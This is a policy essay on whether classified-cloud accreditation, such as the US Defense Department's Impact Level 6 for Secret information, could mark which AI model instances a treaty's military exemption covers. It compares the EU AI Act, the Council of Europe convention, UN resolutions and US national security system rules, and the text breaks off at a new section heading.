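# Classified-cloud accreditation as a boundary for military exemptions in an AI treaty

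## Models, running copies and classified clouds

Governments that negotiate a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) will probably want a military exemption, meaning a clause that removes military, defense or national security matters from some or all of the treaty's duties. Such a clause is fairly easy to apply to a missile, which has no civilian users, but much harder to apply to a commercial AI model. Businesses can use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and since January 2026 US agencies have been able to use it in Microsoft's closed clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, according to the company's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). If the treaty is to cover the copies of a model that businesses use and exempt those that the military uses, its drafters need a way to tell them apart.

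Before US agencies put secret information into a company's data center, government officials formally decide whether that environment may handle information of that sensitivity, a decision called accreditation. One option for a treaty is to count copies of a model as military if they run in an environment with a high enough accreditation, and to count all other copies as civilian. No treaty in force draws the line this way.

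Companies have only recently begun putting AI models on classified government clouds. By May 2024 Microsoft had placed GPT-4 in an isolated Top Secret cloud for the US Defense Department to test, one of the company's technology chiefs told DefenseScoop. (The department is also called the Department of War, a Trump administration rebranding described in MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms*.) By April 2025 Microsoft's AI products were approved for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret government work, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). In May 2026 the Defense Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, would deploy their AI on its classified networks. The government also now has access to newer models than GPT-5.2. Microsoft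 has added three GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government, its cloud for US public agencies, according to its announcement *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*.

### Training, weights and instances

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, perhaps trillions in the biggest models. Developers set these numbers through training. They run text and other data through the function, and a program measures the error in its predictions, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the developers stop and save the numbers, which are called weights. The model consists of these weights and a comparatively short program for combining them.

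Training a leading model takes months of engineering work and millions of dollars in computing, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft. A competitor who steals the finished weights can reuse them, adapt them or sell access to them at negligible extra cost, though they still have to pay for chips and electricity to run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

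Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that starts from finished weights and adjusts them for some purpose. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats initial training as the baseline for all later adaptation, one purpose of which is to make a model recognize and refuse harmful requests. Military customers sometimes want models that refuse less. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", though this request does not show what OpenAI delivered. The evidence from Anthropic is firmer. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a custom set of models that refuse less when handling classified material and are available only to people who work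 in classified environments. Anthropic did not describe how it made them, but fine-tuning is the usual method.

A fine-tuned model is a different file from the original, but it keeps most of what the original training produced. "The same weights" can therefore mean an identical file or a fine-tuned version of it, and a treaty's drafters would have to decide how to treat each.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The computer runs a user's question through the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. An instance is one running copy of the model on particular hardware, with its own filters, logs, users and operator. A popular model has many instances running at once. In one developer's setup, described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a transfer system sends updated weights from the training chips to a fleet of replicas, each of which holds the full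 set, and the same software serves paying customers and internal tests.

Two instances with identical weights can be quite different tools, because so much depends on the setup around them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the setup of GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for unclassified work, which offered no way to connect the model to other programs, to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) or to bring the model into an email inbox. The models differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setup. The department has been dropping Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and by September 2026 it had moved about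 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

A legal duty can attach to a model's weights or to a running instance. Existing rules tend to attach duties to the weights. As *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act depend on the total computing power used to train a model. Such a duty applies before anyone has decided where the copies will run. The paper also collects arguments that these thresholds are not enough on their own, because a user can get more capability from a finished model by using more computing power at inference, for example by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer. A future treaty might well place some duties on the developer who trains a model and others on whoever operates an instance. A rule about where an instance runs can determine only which of the operator's duties apply.

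### How a model gets into a closed network

Clouds for Secret and Top Secret work sit behind what engineers call an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines this strictly as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves between them only by hand and under human control, such as when a person carries a disk from one computer to the other. TechTarget's *Air gapping* uses the term more loosely, and includes "logical" air gaps, in which software separates the systems. Some closed networks also take in data through a data diode, which *Data Diode*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A network with an automatic feed through a diode has no air gap in Shirey's sense, even if no data can get out. A treaty that used the term "air-gapped" would need to specify which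 of these meanings applied.

A model is a file, so it can cross an air gap like any other file. Staff copy the weights onto a storage device, carry it inside, and check that the copy is intact, typically by comparing a short fingerprint of the file with that of the original. Then they load the weights onto the chips that will run them. In May 2025, for example, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a commercial OpenAI model, for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this account from Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

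By Keating's dates, Venado moved to a secure network only that August, so the weights were probably already on the machine when it moved. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the move on August 28, saying only that it had happened earlier in the year. The laboratory planned to use Venado for national security science, including studies of how plutonium ages. Venado is the laboratory's own computer, not a region of a company's cloud, but weights can be carried into a closed cloud on a drive in the same way.

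Because of the air gap, the developer cannot monitor from its own offices the model copy inside a classified cloud, and users there get a newer version only when someone brings it in. Copies that were identical at delivery may come to differ as the developer updates one but not the other.

### Levels of classification

In US practice, "Secret" and "Top Secret" are precisely defined labels for information, not computers. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some unclassified information is also controlled. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines controlled unclassified information as government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or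 government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Other unclassified information has no such controls. A "Secret cloud" is a cloud that officials have approved for information up to the Secret level.

Classification does not depend on whether the military is involved. The list of subjects that officials may classify under Obama's order begins with military plans and weapons systems, but it also includes foreign relations, economic matters that bear on national security, and programs for safeguarding nuclear materials. A diplomat's cable can be Secret, while much of an army's daily work, such as ordering spare parts, may not be classified at all.

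### The environment boundary

Suppose a treaty obliged each state to have powerful models tested, report serious accidents and admit inspectors. An exemption would free the systems it covered from some or all of those duties. A government could leave an exempt system untested without breaching the treaty, and other governments would have no right under the treaty to ask about it. Too wide a definition of "military" would let a state exempt civilian systems, but too narrow a definition may lead states with large armed forces to decline to sign.

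The environment boundary is one way to write that definition. As an exact rule it reads:

> An instance of an AI model is exempt while, and only while, it runs in a deployment environment that a state party has accredited for information at or above level L.

The deployment environment is the running instance's hardware, network, facility and staff. The drafters choose the classification level L. For the United States, the obvious choice is Secret, which corresponds to Impact Level 6 on the Defense Department's scale for cloud services. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as covering networks that handle secret data. Other states would need their own equivalents.

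With L set at Secret, an instance of GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is exempt, but an instance that serves an insurance firm is not. If an operator shuts down the exempt instance and starts the same weights in an ordinary data center, the new instance is not exempt. Training on an ordinary commercial cluster is not exempt either, even if the developer plans to deliver the resulting model to an air-gapped network the next day. The exemption does not depend on the user's purpose or employer, or on who developed the model. Relying on accreditation instead creates problems, but it is attractive because purposes are hard to prove, while an accreditation is a formal decision by an identifiable official.

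The rule is worth having only if the line falls near the edge of military use, but it may fail to exempt some military uses and exempt some non-military ones. The Defense Department reports that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so with L at Secret, all of that use would fall under the treaty, while a diplomat's questions to a model in a Secret cloud would be exempt. How much this mismatch matters depends on which uses the treaty's drafters most want to cover and which ones military powers most want to shield.

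The boundary also has to account for the same weights being used on both sides of it. If training gives a model a flaw or a dangerous skill, every faithful copy will have it, whichever side the copy runs on. When a duty concerns the weights themselves, such as testing whether a model can help design a weapon, the result may therefore be the same on both sides. A copy can also be carried across the boundary on a portable drive.

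## How existing AI rules define what is military

Several AI rules exempt military or national security matters. The European Union's AI Act defines its exemption by the AI's purpose, a Council of Europe convention by subject matter, and a US government policy by the kind of computer system the AI is part of. None of these exemptions depends on accreditation, although part of the US definition comes close.

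Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to three customers, who all run the same weights. An insurance firm uses its instance to process claims. An army has an instance on an unclassified office platform, where staff draft reports and order spare parts. A government department runs an instance in a Secret cloud, which military planners share with diplomats. If level L is set at Secret, the environment boundary exempts only the department's instance.

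### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on companies that sell AI in the EU and on organizations that use it. Its military exemption, Article 2(3), covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 2*. The exemption applies regardless of the type of organization. A private contractor that analyzes satellite images for an army can therefore claim it, but being an army is not enough to qualify.

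Because the exemption extends to marketing, it also covers a product that a firm develops on its own initiative and sells only to armed forces. ECNL (2022), a European legal organization that supports civil society groups, pointed out that an earlier draft left the status of such products unclear. ECNL also found it unclear whether exempt military activities included peacekeeping and conflict prevention. That question is still open to dispute because Article 2(3) lists three kinds of purpose but defines none of them.

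A system may also serve several purposes, or change purpose after its sale. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers both cases. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot override an article. If an army puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. If a firm sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the firm must comply, but a military customer's military use stays outside the Act, as does an army's military use of a product sold as civilian. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

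In the example, the developer has to comply because it also sells to an insurer, and the military planners' use is exempt. The diplomats' use is harder to classify, because foreign affairs is not one of the three listed purposes and a question about fishing quotas may have little to do with national security. If their use doesn't count, the people who share the instance are not using it "exclusively" for exempt purposes. The words "where and in so far" suggest that only the diplomats would lose the exemption, but then whether it applies can change from one query to the next. The army's office platform is also hard to classify. Ordering spare parts is plausibly a defence purpose, but screening applicants for a civilian desk job is less plausibly one, even for an army, and the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

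The line is even harder to draw for police and border agencies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish from public security, which is not. A model that searches messages for signs of a planned bombing could serve either. The paper's abstract adds that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law, so a future court ruling might narrow it.

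The Act's military exemption refers only to AI systems, the products that people use. The Act treats these separately from general-purpose AI models, which can be part of many such products. INNOQ's *Article 2*, another online copy of the text, lists both among the things the Act covers. Read literally, the exemption leaves a developer's duties for the model in place, even if every customer is an army. The developer of a military-only model could reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and that duties on the model would interfere with those powers. Neither reading is clearly right. The dispute hardly matters for the developer in the example, because the sale to the insurer triggers the model duties anyway. An environment boundary avoids the question because it affects only the operator's duties.

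### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, treats national security and national defence differently. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. In its proposal for the EU to join, the European Commission (2025) explained that these activities must still be consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions and processes. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, and no such conditions apply to them.

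According to the Commission, the exclusion of defence follows from the Council of Europe's founding treaty, its Statute. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how states would want to treat military AI without that constraint, which would not apply to an AI treaty negotiated elsewhere.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that applies to any type of entity, including private companies. The human rights condition only partly addresses this, because it mostly repeats obligations that states already have. The clause also does not specify who decides what counts as a national security interest, a familiar problem with security exceptions in trade agreements. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) offers guidance on such points but states that it is not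 an authoritative interpretation.

Under the convention, the army's office platform is probably outside the scope, since "matters relating to national defence" is broad enough to include spare parts. Two rules apply to the instance in the Secret cloud. The planners' work is defence, which is exempt without conditions. The diplomats' work is exempt only if it protects national security, and that exemption has conditions. Military intelligence fits both descriptions, so a government that wanted to avoid the conditions would have a reason to call it defence.

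### The UN's "non-military domain"

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks. The preamble of its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits both to the "non-military domain", but the resolution does not define the term.

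A June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) excluded "the development or use" of AI for military purposes from the resolution's scope. The July draft dropped those words and extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, much as in the final version. Because the June wording named both development and use, a reader could ask whether each had a military purpose. Under that wording, a commercial developer with no military customer in mind would not have been developing AI for military purposes, whatever an army later did with the product.

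Suppose the panel wants to report that the model in the example is good at finding security holes in software. The insurer's instance is plainly civilian, but the finding also applies to the instance in the Secret cloud, because the weights are the same. The panel could probably publish the finding by discussing the model without mentioning the army. This unclear limit is tolerable for a scientific panel, since the worst outcome is a gap in a report, but an inspector working under a treaty would need to know exactly which buildings they had a right to enter.

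The UN has a separate process for military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities. A model that both insurers and armies use falls within the scope of both this process and the civilian one.

### National security systems in US policy

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which governs how US agencies use AI. It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI with significant effects on people, and to stop using that AI if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. The memorandum exempts AI "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system. A companion memorandum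 on purchasing has a similar exemption, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

The memorandum's definition of an agency includes the military departments, so the Defense Department as a whole is not exempt, and whether the safeguards apply to an army's AI depends on the system. The word "when" also limits the exemption to AI in a particular use, so the same model can be exempt in one system and covered in another.

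A statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552, defines a national security system. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile extends to systems that contractors run for an agency, so a commercial cloud can qualify. A system can meet the definition in either of two ways, which NIST's *national security system*, a glossary entry, sets out together:

- By function. The system involves intelligence activities, codes and ciphers related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", unless it is for routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management.
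- By classification. Procedures for classified information protect the system at all times, in the interest of national defense or foreign policy.

Of the existing definitions, the one based on classification is most similar to the environment boundary. A system that is always under the protections for classified information counts as a national security system, even if its users do nothing military with it. So the diplomats in the example are exempt along with the planners, and nobody has to examine their questions. The insurer's instance is not a national security system, because the firm does not run it for an agency.

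The definition by function sometimes gives a different result from the environment boundary. Unclassified missile guidance software is part of a national security system, but the environment boundary would leave it under the treaty. For the army's office platform, the two mostly give the same result. Ordering spare parts is logistics, which the statute excludes as routine, so M-25-21 would apply. But if officers used the platform to help plan an operation, someone would have to decide whether it had become "critical" to a military mission, and the statute has no test for how much military use is enough.

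Even the US government has trouble deciding which systems count as national security systems. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) keeps the statutory definition and notes that civilian agencies run some of these systems. It requires every agency to keep an inventory of them and orders a working group to "deconflict" how civilian agencies identify them. Foreign governments would find it much harder to identify these systems because they lack the agencies' access to them.

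Other policies cover the AI in national security systems that M-25-21 exempts. A footnote in M-25-21 refers agencies to some of them, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum deals specifically with national security AI. A military exemption in a treaty might come with no substitute rules. Unless the negotiators wrote separate rules for exempt instances, other states would have to rely on whatever each government chose to require of itself.

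### Draft treaties without an exemption

Some proposed AI treaties have no military exemption. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI above a limit initially set at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs during training. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. If training the model in the example took more than 10^24 FLOP, the ban would apply to the insurer, the army and the diplomats.

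*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but allow people to keep running existing models. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10^23 FLOP, and any run above 10^22 FLOP would need inspectors' approval. An army fine-tuning a model would face the same limits as an insurer. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but its list does not mention military use.

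Scher and colleagues did accommodate military secrecy in how inspectors check compliance. Under their draft, a country must place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". In their notes, they accept that militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers, but still consider it necessary to verify that nobody is using those centers for dangerous AI work. They also worry that states might see different inspection methods as unfair. A Secret cloud would get different inspections, but the limits on training would still apply.

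These drafts omit the exemption because they are meant to prevent a catastrophe that an AI far more capable than people could cause for everyone, whoever built it. Exempting armies would let the most capable states continue the projects the treaty was supposed to stop. The AI Act mainly aims to make products safe and protect people's rights, and it can do much of that in civilian life even if armies are exempt. An environment boundary therefore suits treaty duties on product safety and rights much better than duties meant to prevent a catastrophe.

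Other proposals exclude military AI from the start. *International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), for example, covers civilian AI and proposes certifying jurisdictions. A treaty limited to civilian AI would still need a rule for deciding which AI is civilian.

### Four tests for a boundary

Other governments must be able to tell whether an AI instance counts as military without reading its secret work. Its purpose is hard to observe, because the same chips run the same weights whether a question concerns fishing quotas or an air strike. The US category of national security systems is also hard to observe from outside. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies leave AI in these systems out of their inventories, and the newer inventories of the systems themselves go to the director of the National Security Agency. Large groups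 of chips are easier to observe. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, partly from their size and power use, but locating a data center does not show whether its work is military.

**The boundary captures what the treaty is meant to exempt.** A boundary can fail by exempting civilian work or by leaving military work under the treaty. Congress tried to limit the first error when it excluded payroll and logistics from the functional definition of a national security system. The number of misplaced AI instances is a poor measure of fit, because a thousand instances drafting army memos under treaty rules may cause no problems, while a single exempt instance that runs cyberattacks could matter a great deal.

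**A good boundary is hard to manipulate.** A government can label a civilian project "national security" just by writing a memo. A better boundary would make it hard to move AI to the exempt side, or would make the AI less useful for civilian work once it was there. Numerical limits are harder to evade by relabeling, but people can still game them. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to split up their chips to stay below the 16-chip limit, and their draft forbids this. Moving AI back out should also be hard, since a government might take an instance out of the exempt category for a day to pass an inspection.

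A treaty's military exemption needs a boundary that states with different legal systems can apply. The US definition depends on what American law keeps classified, and the EU AI Act leaves national security largely to each member state. Countries also define more basic terms differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions it studied define general-purpose AI. Fifteen of them rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself. Treaty drafters could write a common definition of the exempt category or list each state's nearest equivalent. A list would be quicker to agree on, but states with looser rules for their equivalent category would get a wider exemption.

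## What a cloud accreditation certifies

The environment boundary relies on a decision that governments already make for their own reasons, so its meaning depends on what officials check before they approve a cloud. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves commercial cloud services for the Defense Department, lists the requirements for US military clouds up to the Secret level in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Release 2 of the guide, dated January 30, 2025, is more than 100 pages long and mostly covers how a company must protect the department's data.

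### The four Impact Levels

The guide sorts cloud services into Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into neighboring levels. The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable.

| Level | Information it may hold | Who may share the hardware | How Defense Department users connect |
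|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information that needs little protection | Anyone, including businesses and the public | Over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information and other nonpublic military data | Mainly federal, state, local and tribal governments and their contractors, but sometimes other businesses | Over the department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
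| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Over the unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies, and contractors that run Secret systems for them | Over the department's Secret network, SIPRNet |

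Cloud companies usually divide one physical computer among several customers and use software to keep them apart, which engineers call logical or virtual separation. Under physical separation, customers use different machines. At level 5, DISA requires physical separation from every customer outside the federal government, including state and local governments, and only logical separation between federal customers. But another passage of DISA's guide allows "logical separation, and not necessarily physical separation" from other unclassified clouds at levels 2, 4 and 5, and a note marks the level 5 rules as under review. A treaty that drew its line at level 5 would therefore rely on an unsettled rule.

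The level 6 rules are clearer. They repeat the level 5 requirements on who must be physically separate from whom, and add these:

- The hardware must be dedicated to the Secret cloud, and must stand in a facility approved for information at least as highly classified as anything the cloud holds.
- The cloud must be a closed, self-contained environment, and this includes the systems that the company uses to manage it.
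- Company staff with access to the systems or the information must be US citizens.

Level 6 is also the only level whose separation rules cover the room or building. The rules for the other levels cover only the machines and the network between them.

A "closed" cloud need not be strictly air-gapped. DISA lets the Secret network reach a company's data center over commercial carriers' lines if strong encryption protects the traffic. Some users, such as traveling executives with special equipment, can connect from the internet through approved gateways. A treaty that exempted only air-gapped systems could therefore fail to exempt clouds that the United States treats as fully Secret.

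### A rating of information, not of work

The definitions of the levels do not depend on whether the work is military. Level 4 can hold data "used in direct support of military or contingency operations", on hardware that the department may share with a state government. Level 6 can serve any federal agency with a suitable Secret network. DISA's example of a shared federal cloud is one used by DISA itself and the State Department, so it is ordinary for diplomats to share an instance with military planners.

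A customer may also pick a higher level than its data needs, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), a companion document for the department's cloud customers, though it recommends choosing a level to suit the risk. The main guide's definition of level 6 allows some sensitive unclassified data. Contractors that run a Secret system for the department can, with approval, use a level 6 cloud for their general storage of Secret defense information.

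If the treaty's line is at Secret, an agency could therefore gain an exemption for unclassified AI work by running it in a Secret cloud, without breaking any rule of the Impact Level scale. Everyone who used the AI would then need access to a Secret network, which would be a serious obstacle for a tool meant for a million employees but a minor one for a project with 20.

### How a service gets approved

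A company that wants to sell an AI service to the Defense Department at level 5 must first get some part of the department, such as the Army, to sponsor the service. The company then hires an outside assessor to test the service against a long list of security controls, which are requirements for things like who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how quickly the company fixes flaws.

That list starts from FedRAMP, a government-wide program for checking the security of cloud services and approving the assessors. Levels 5 and 6 build on FedRAMP's most demanding set of controls. The department adds its own controls and further ones for national security systems, and level 6 has an extra set for classified information.

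DISA's own assessors review the results and estimate the remaining risk, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. This authorization is the department's general approval of a particular cloud service at a particular level. DISA defines it as an acknowledgment of risk, and it does not guarantee safety.

The customer then needs its own approval. An official responsible for the customer's system reviews the provisional authorization and the customer's planned use of the service, then accepts the risk by granting an authority to operate. If an Army office builds a planning tool on a company's servers, the provisional authorization covers the servers, storage and network, while the authority to operate covers the tool. If the office buys a finished product, the provisional authorization covers most of it, and the office is mainly responsible for its user accounts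 and its staff's conduct. An authority to operate from one part of the department normally applies only there, although DISA can issue a department-wide one for some services.

To keep its approval, the company must scan for vulnerabilities every month, undergo an assessment every year, fix high-risk flaws within 30 days and give 30 days' notice of significant changes. DISA can revoke the provisional authorization of a company that falls short, though it calls this an extreme measure. Under the environment boundary, an instance is exempt only while its environment is accredited, so a revocation could immediately bring it under the treaty, even if no one had moved it. Drafters might want a grace period, or they might see the threat of losing the exemption as a useful incentive.

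#### Why level 6 starts with a contract

At levels 4 and 5, a company that runs a cloud in its own data centers normally needs the provisional authorization before it can win a Defense Department contract. At level 6, the contract normally comes first, because the company's facility needs a security clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees how contractors protect classified information. The agency can clear the facility only once there is a contract with a DD-254, the form that sets out the contract's security requirements. DISA points out that a company therefore cannot get a level 6 authorization before it has a contract, unless its service already runs in a facility cleared for other government work.

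Staff who support a level 6 service also need clearances. All of them must have passed at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance, and at least five must have passed a more thorough one so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

These requirements make it hard for a company to exploit the boundary without government help. An AI developer that wanted to avoid treaty inspections could not declare its own data center Secret. It would need a government agency to award it a contract involving classified information, and government officials to clear the site. The requirements are much weaker protection against a government that wants to help the company, since the same government awards the contract, clears the building and grants the authorization.

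How long accreditation takes would affect how easily a government could create exempt environments, but the guide doesn't give a total time or cost. If a company wants the National Security Agency to approve its service for managing encryption keys, that review takes at least three months. If a service has no earlier federal approval to build on, the part of the department that wants it must find the resources for a full assessment. These details don't show how fast a determined government could move. The department's chief information officer can also waive the rule that a company needs authorization before it gets the contract.

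### Which approval a treaty should name

DISA grants each provisional authorization to one service, not to everything a company sells or to a building. If an AI company runs its product on another company's approved servers, the product still needs its own authorization, though the AI company can rely on the controls that the server company already meets. A treaty that exempted "Microsoft's government cloud" or "the data center in Virginia" would therefore exempt something that no official had accredited.

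An authorization doesn't cover copies of a service, either. Suppose the department approves a company's cloud and then asks for a second installation in a military building. The existing authorization helps the assessors, but it doesn't directly apply to the new installation, because the hardware and location have changed. US officials already approve two installations of the same software separately, and the environment boundary would treat two instances of the same model similarly.

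A treaty that required a provisional authorization at level 6 would leave out many computers that are clearly governmental. A cloud that the Defense Department owns gets an authority to operate, which can take the place of a provisional authorization. Under the guide, computers that an organization assembles for its own use are not cloud services. Los Alamos' Venado supercomputer is one example, and the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department anyway. The rule's broader wording, "accredited for information at or above level L", avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on one department's type of certificate.

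That wording also leaves unclear whether an interim authority counts as accreditation. DISA allows a private cloud on military premises to connect to the network for testing under such an authority, before anyone has approved it for regular use. If the interim authority counted, a government could claim the exemption for an environment that had not passed the full assessment. If it did not, a military system might fall under the treaty during testing and become exempt once it entered service. Counting interim approvals for a limited period, perhaps six months, would reduce both problems.

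#### Location and hardware

The department can treat part of a commercial data center as if it were on a military base, provided the equipment there is dedicated and kept in a separate room or cage, or at least in locked cabinets. Classified systems may need stronger physical protection than this, but the same principle applies, so an exempt room could be down the hall from a room full of civilian servers.

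The machines could also be abroad. DISA requires data to stay in places under exclusive US jurisdiction, which can include American bases in other countries, depending on agreements with the host governments. An instance on a US base in Germany might therefore run in an environment accredited by one treaty party on the territory of another. The draft rule would exempt that instance because it requires only that "a state party" accredited the environment, though Germany might reasonably want a say.

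Although level 6 hardware is dedicated, DISA expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of what the company sells commercially. A treaty inspector therefore could not recognize an exempt environment by its chips or layout. Its isolation, cleared staff and official approval distinguish it, but a government can later remove all three, and the processors could then in principle go to civilian work. On military premises, however, the guide bars a company from reusing level 6 storage hardware at a lower classification level.

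The phrase "exact or close copy" refers to infrastructure, so it is not evidence that a level 6 cloud has the same models as the commercial one.

### Above Secret

The guide covers information classified up to and including Secret. DISA refers customers with more sensitive work to other Defense Department policies and notes that the intelligence community offers its own approved cloud services above that level.

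Those services come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, first issued in 2008. The directive makes the head of each agency responsible for the risks of its computer systems. The head appoints officials who weigh a system's risk against its value to the agency's mission and decide whether to accredit it. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's accreditations where they can, so that a company does not have to repeat the whole process for every customer. Much like the Defense Department's rules, the directive governs a process of accepting risk, but it does not use Impact Levels. It applies to an agency's own systems as well as to commercial clouds.

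Several companies run clouds for classified work. Amazon Web Services opened a Top Secret region, a group of data centers cut off from the internet, for the Central Intelligence Agency in 2014 and added a second in 2021. It has run a region for Secret work since 2017. Microsoft's closed clouds are Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. Oracle runs isolated regions for US national security customers. Google offers a disconnected version of its cloud that can be installed in a customer's own building. A treaty that exempted Top Secret "regions" might not cover Google's version, which is another reason to define the exempt environment by its accreditation rather than by a product category.

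#### The missing level 7

Defense officials have also begun to use the term "Impact Level 7" for some classified networks where companies are to deploy AI. The number suggests information above Secret. But the January 2025 guide has no level 7, and the companion overview lists only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The term may refer to an internal standard or be shorthand for Top Secret networks.

This hardly matters in conversation, where people know which networks they mean, but it would matter a lot in a treaty. If the text exempted AI at "Impact Level 6 or 7", other parties would have no published rules for who could share level 7 hardware, where it could be located or who approved it. The United States could then decide what the term covered after everyone had signed. With L defined as Secret, the treaty would not need the term, because an environment accredited for Top Secret information is above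 Secret whatever number officials give it.

The published levels change too. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services*, an earlier revision of the department's requirements opened the possibility of higher authorization levels for services that separated the department's data physically and not just logically. In August 2025, DISA issued a new release of another document for cloud customers, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide*.

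FedRAMP has since changed the terms the January 2025 guide relies on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the program replaced its Low, Moderate and High ratings with classes B, C and D, and added a transitional class A for companies that plan to earn a higher one. A treaty that copied the phrase "FedRAMP High" in 2025 would have been out of date a year later.

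Changes to the Defense Department's guide take effect when DISA publishes them, although companies get time to comply. If a treaty referred to "Impact Level 6 as defined by DISA", a US agency could widen or narrow the exemption without asking the other parties. If the treaty instead cited the guide of January 2025, its definition would stay fixed while practice changed. A better option is to write the essential properties into the treaty itself, such as dedicated hardware, a closed network and formal approval for Secret information. The United States could then revise other requirements, such as password rules, without amending the treaty.

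### Whether anyone examines the model

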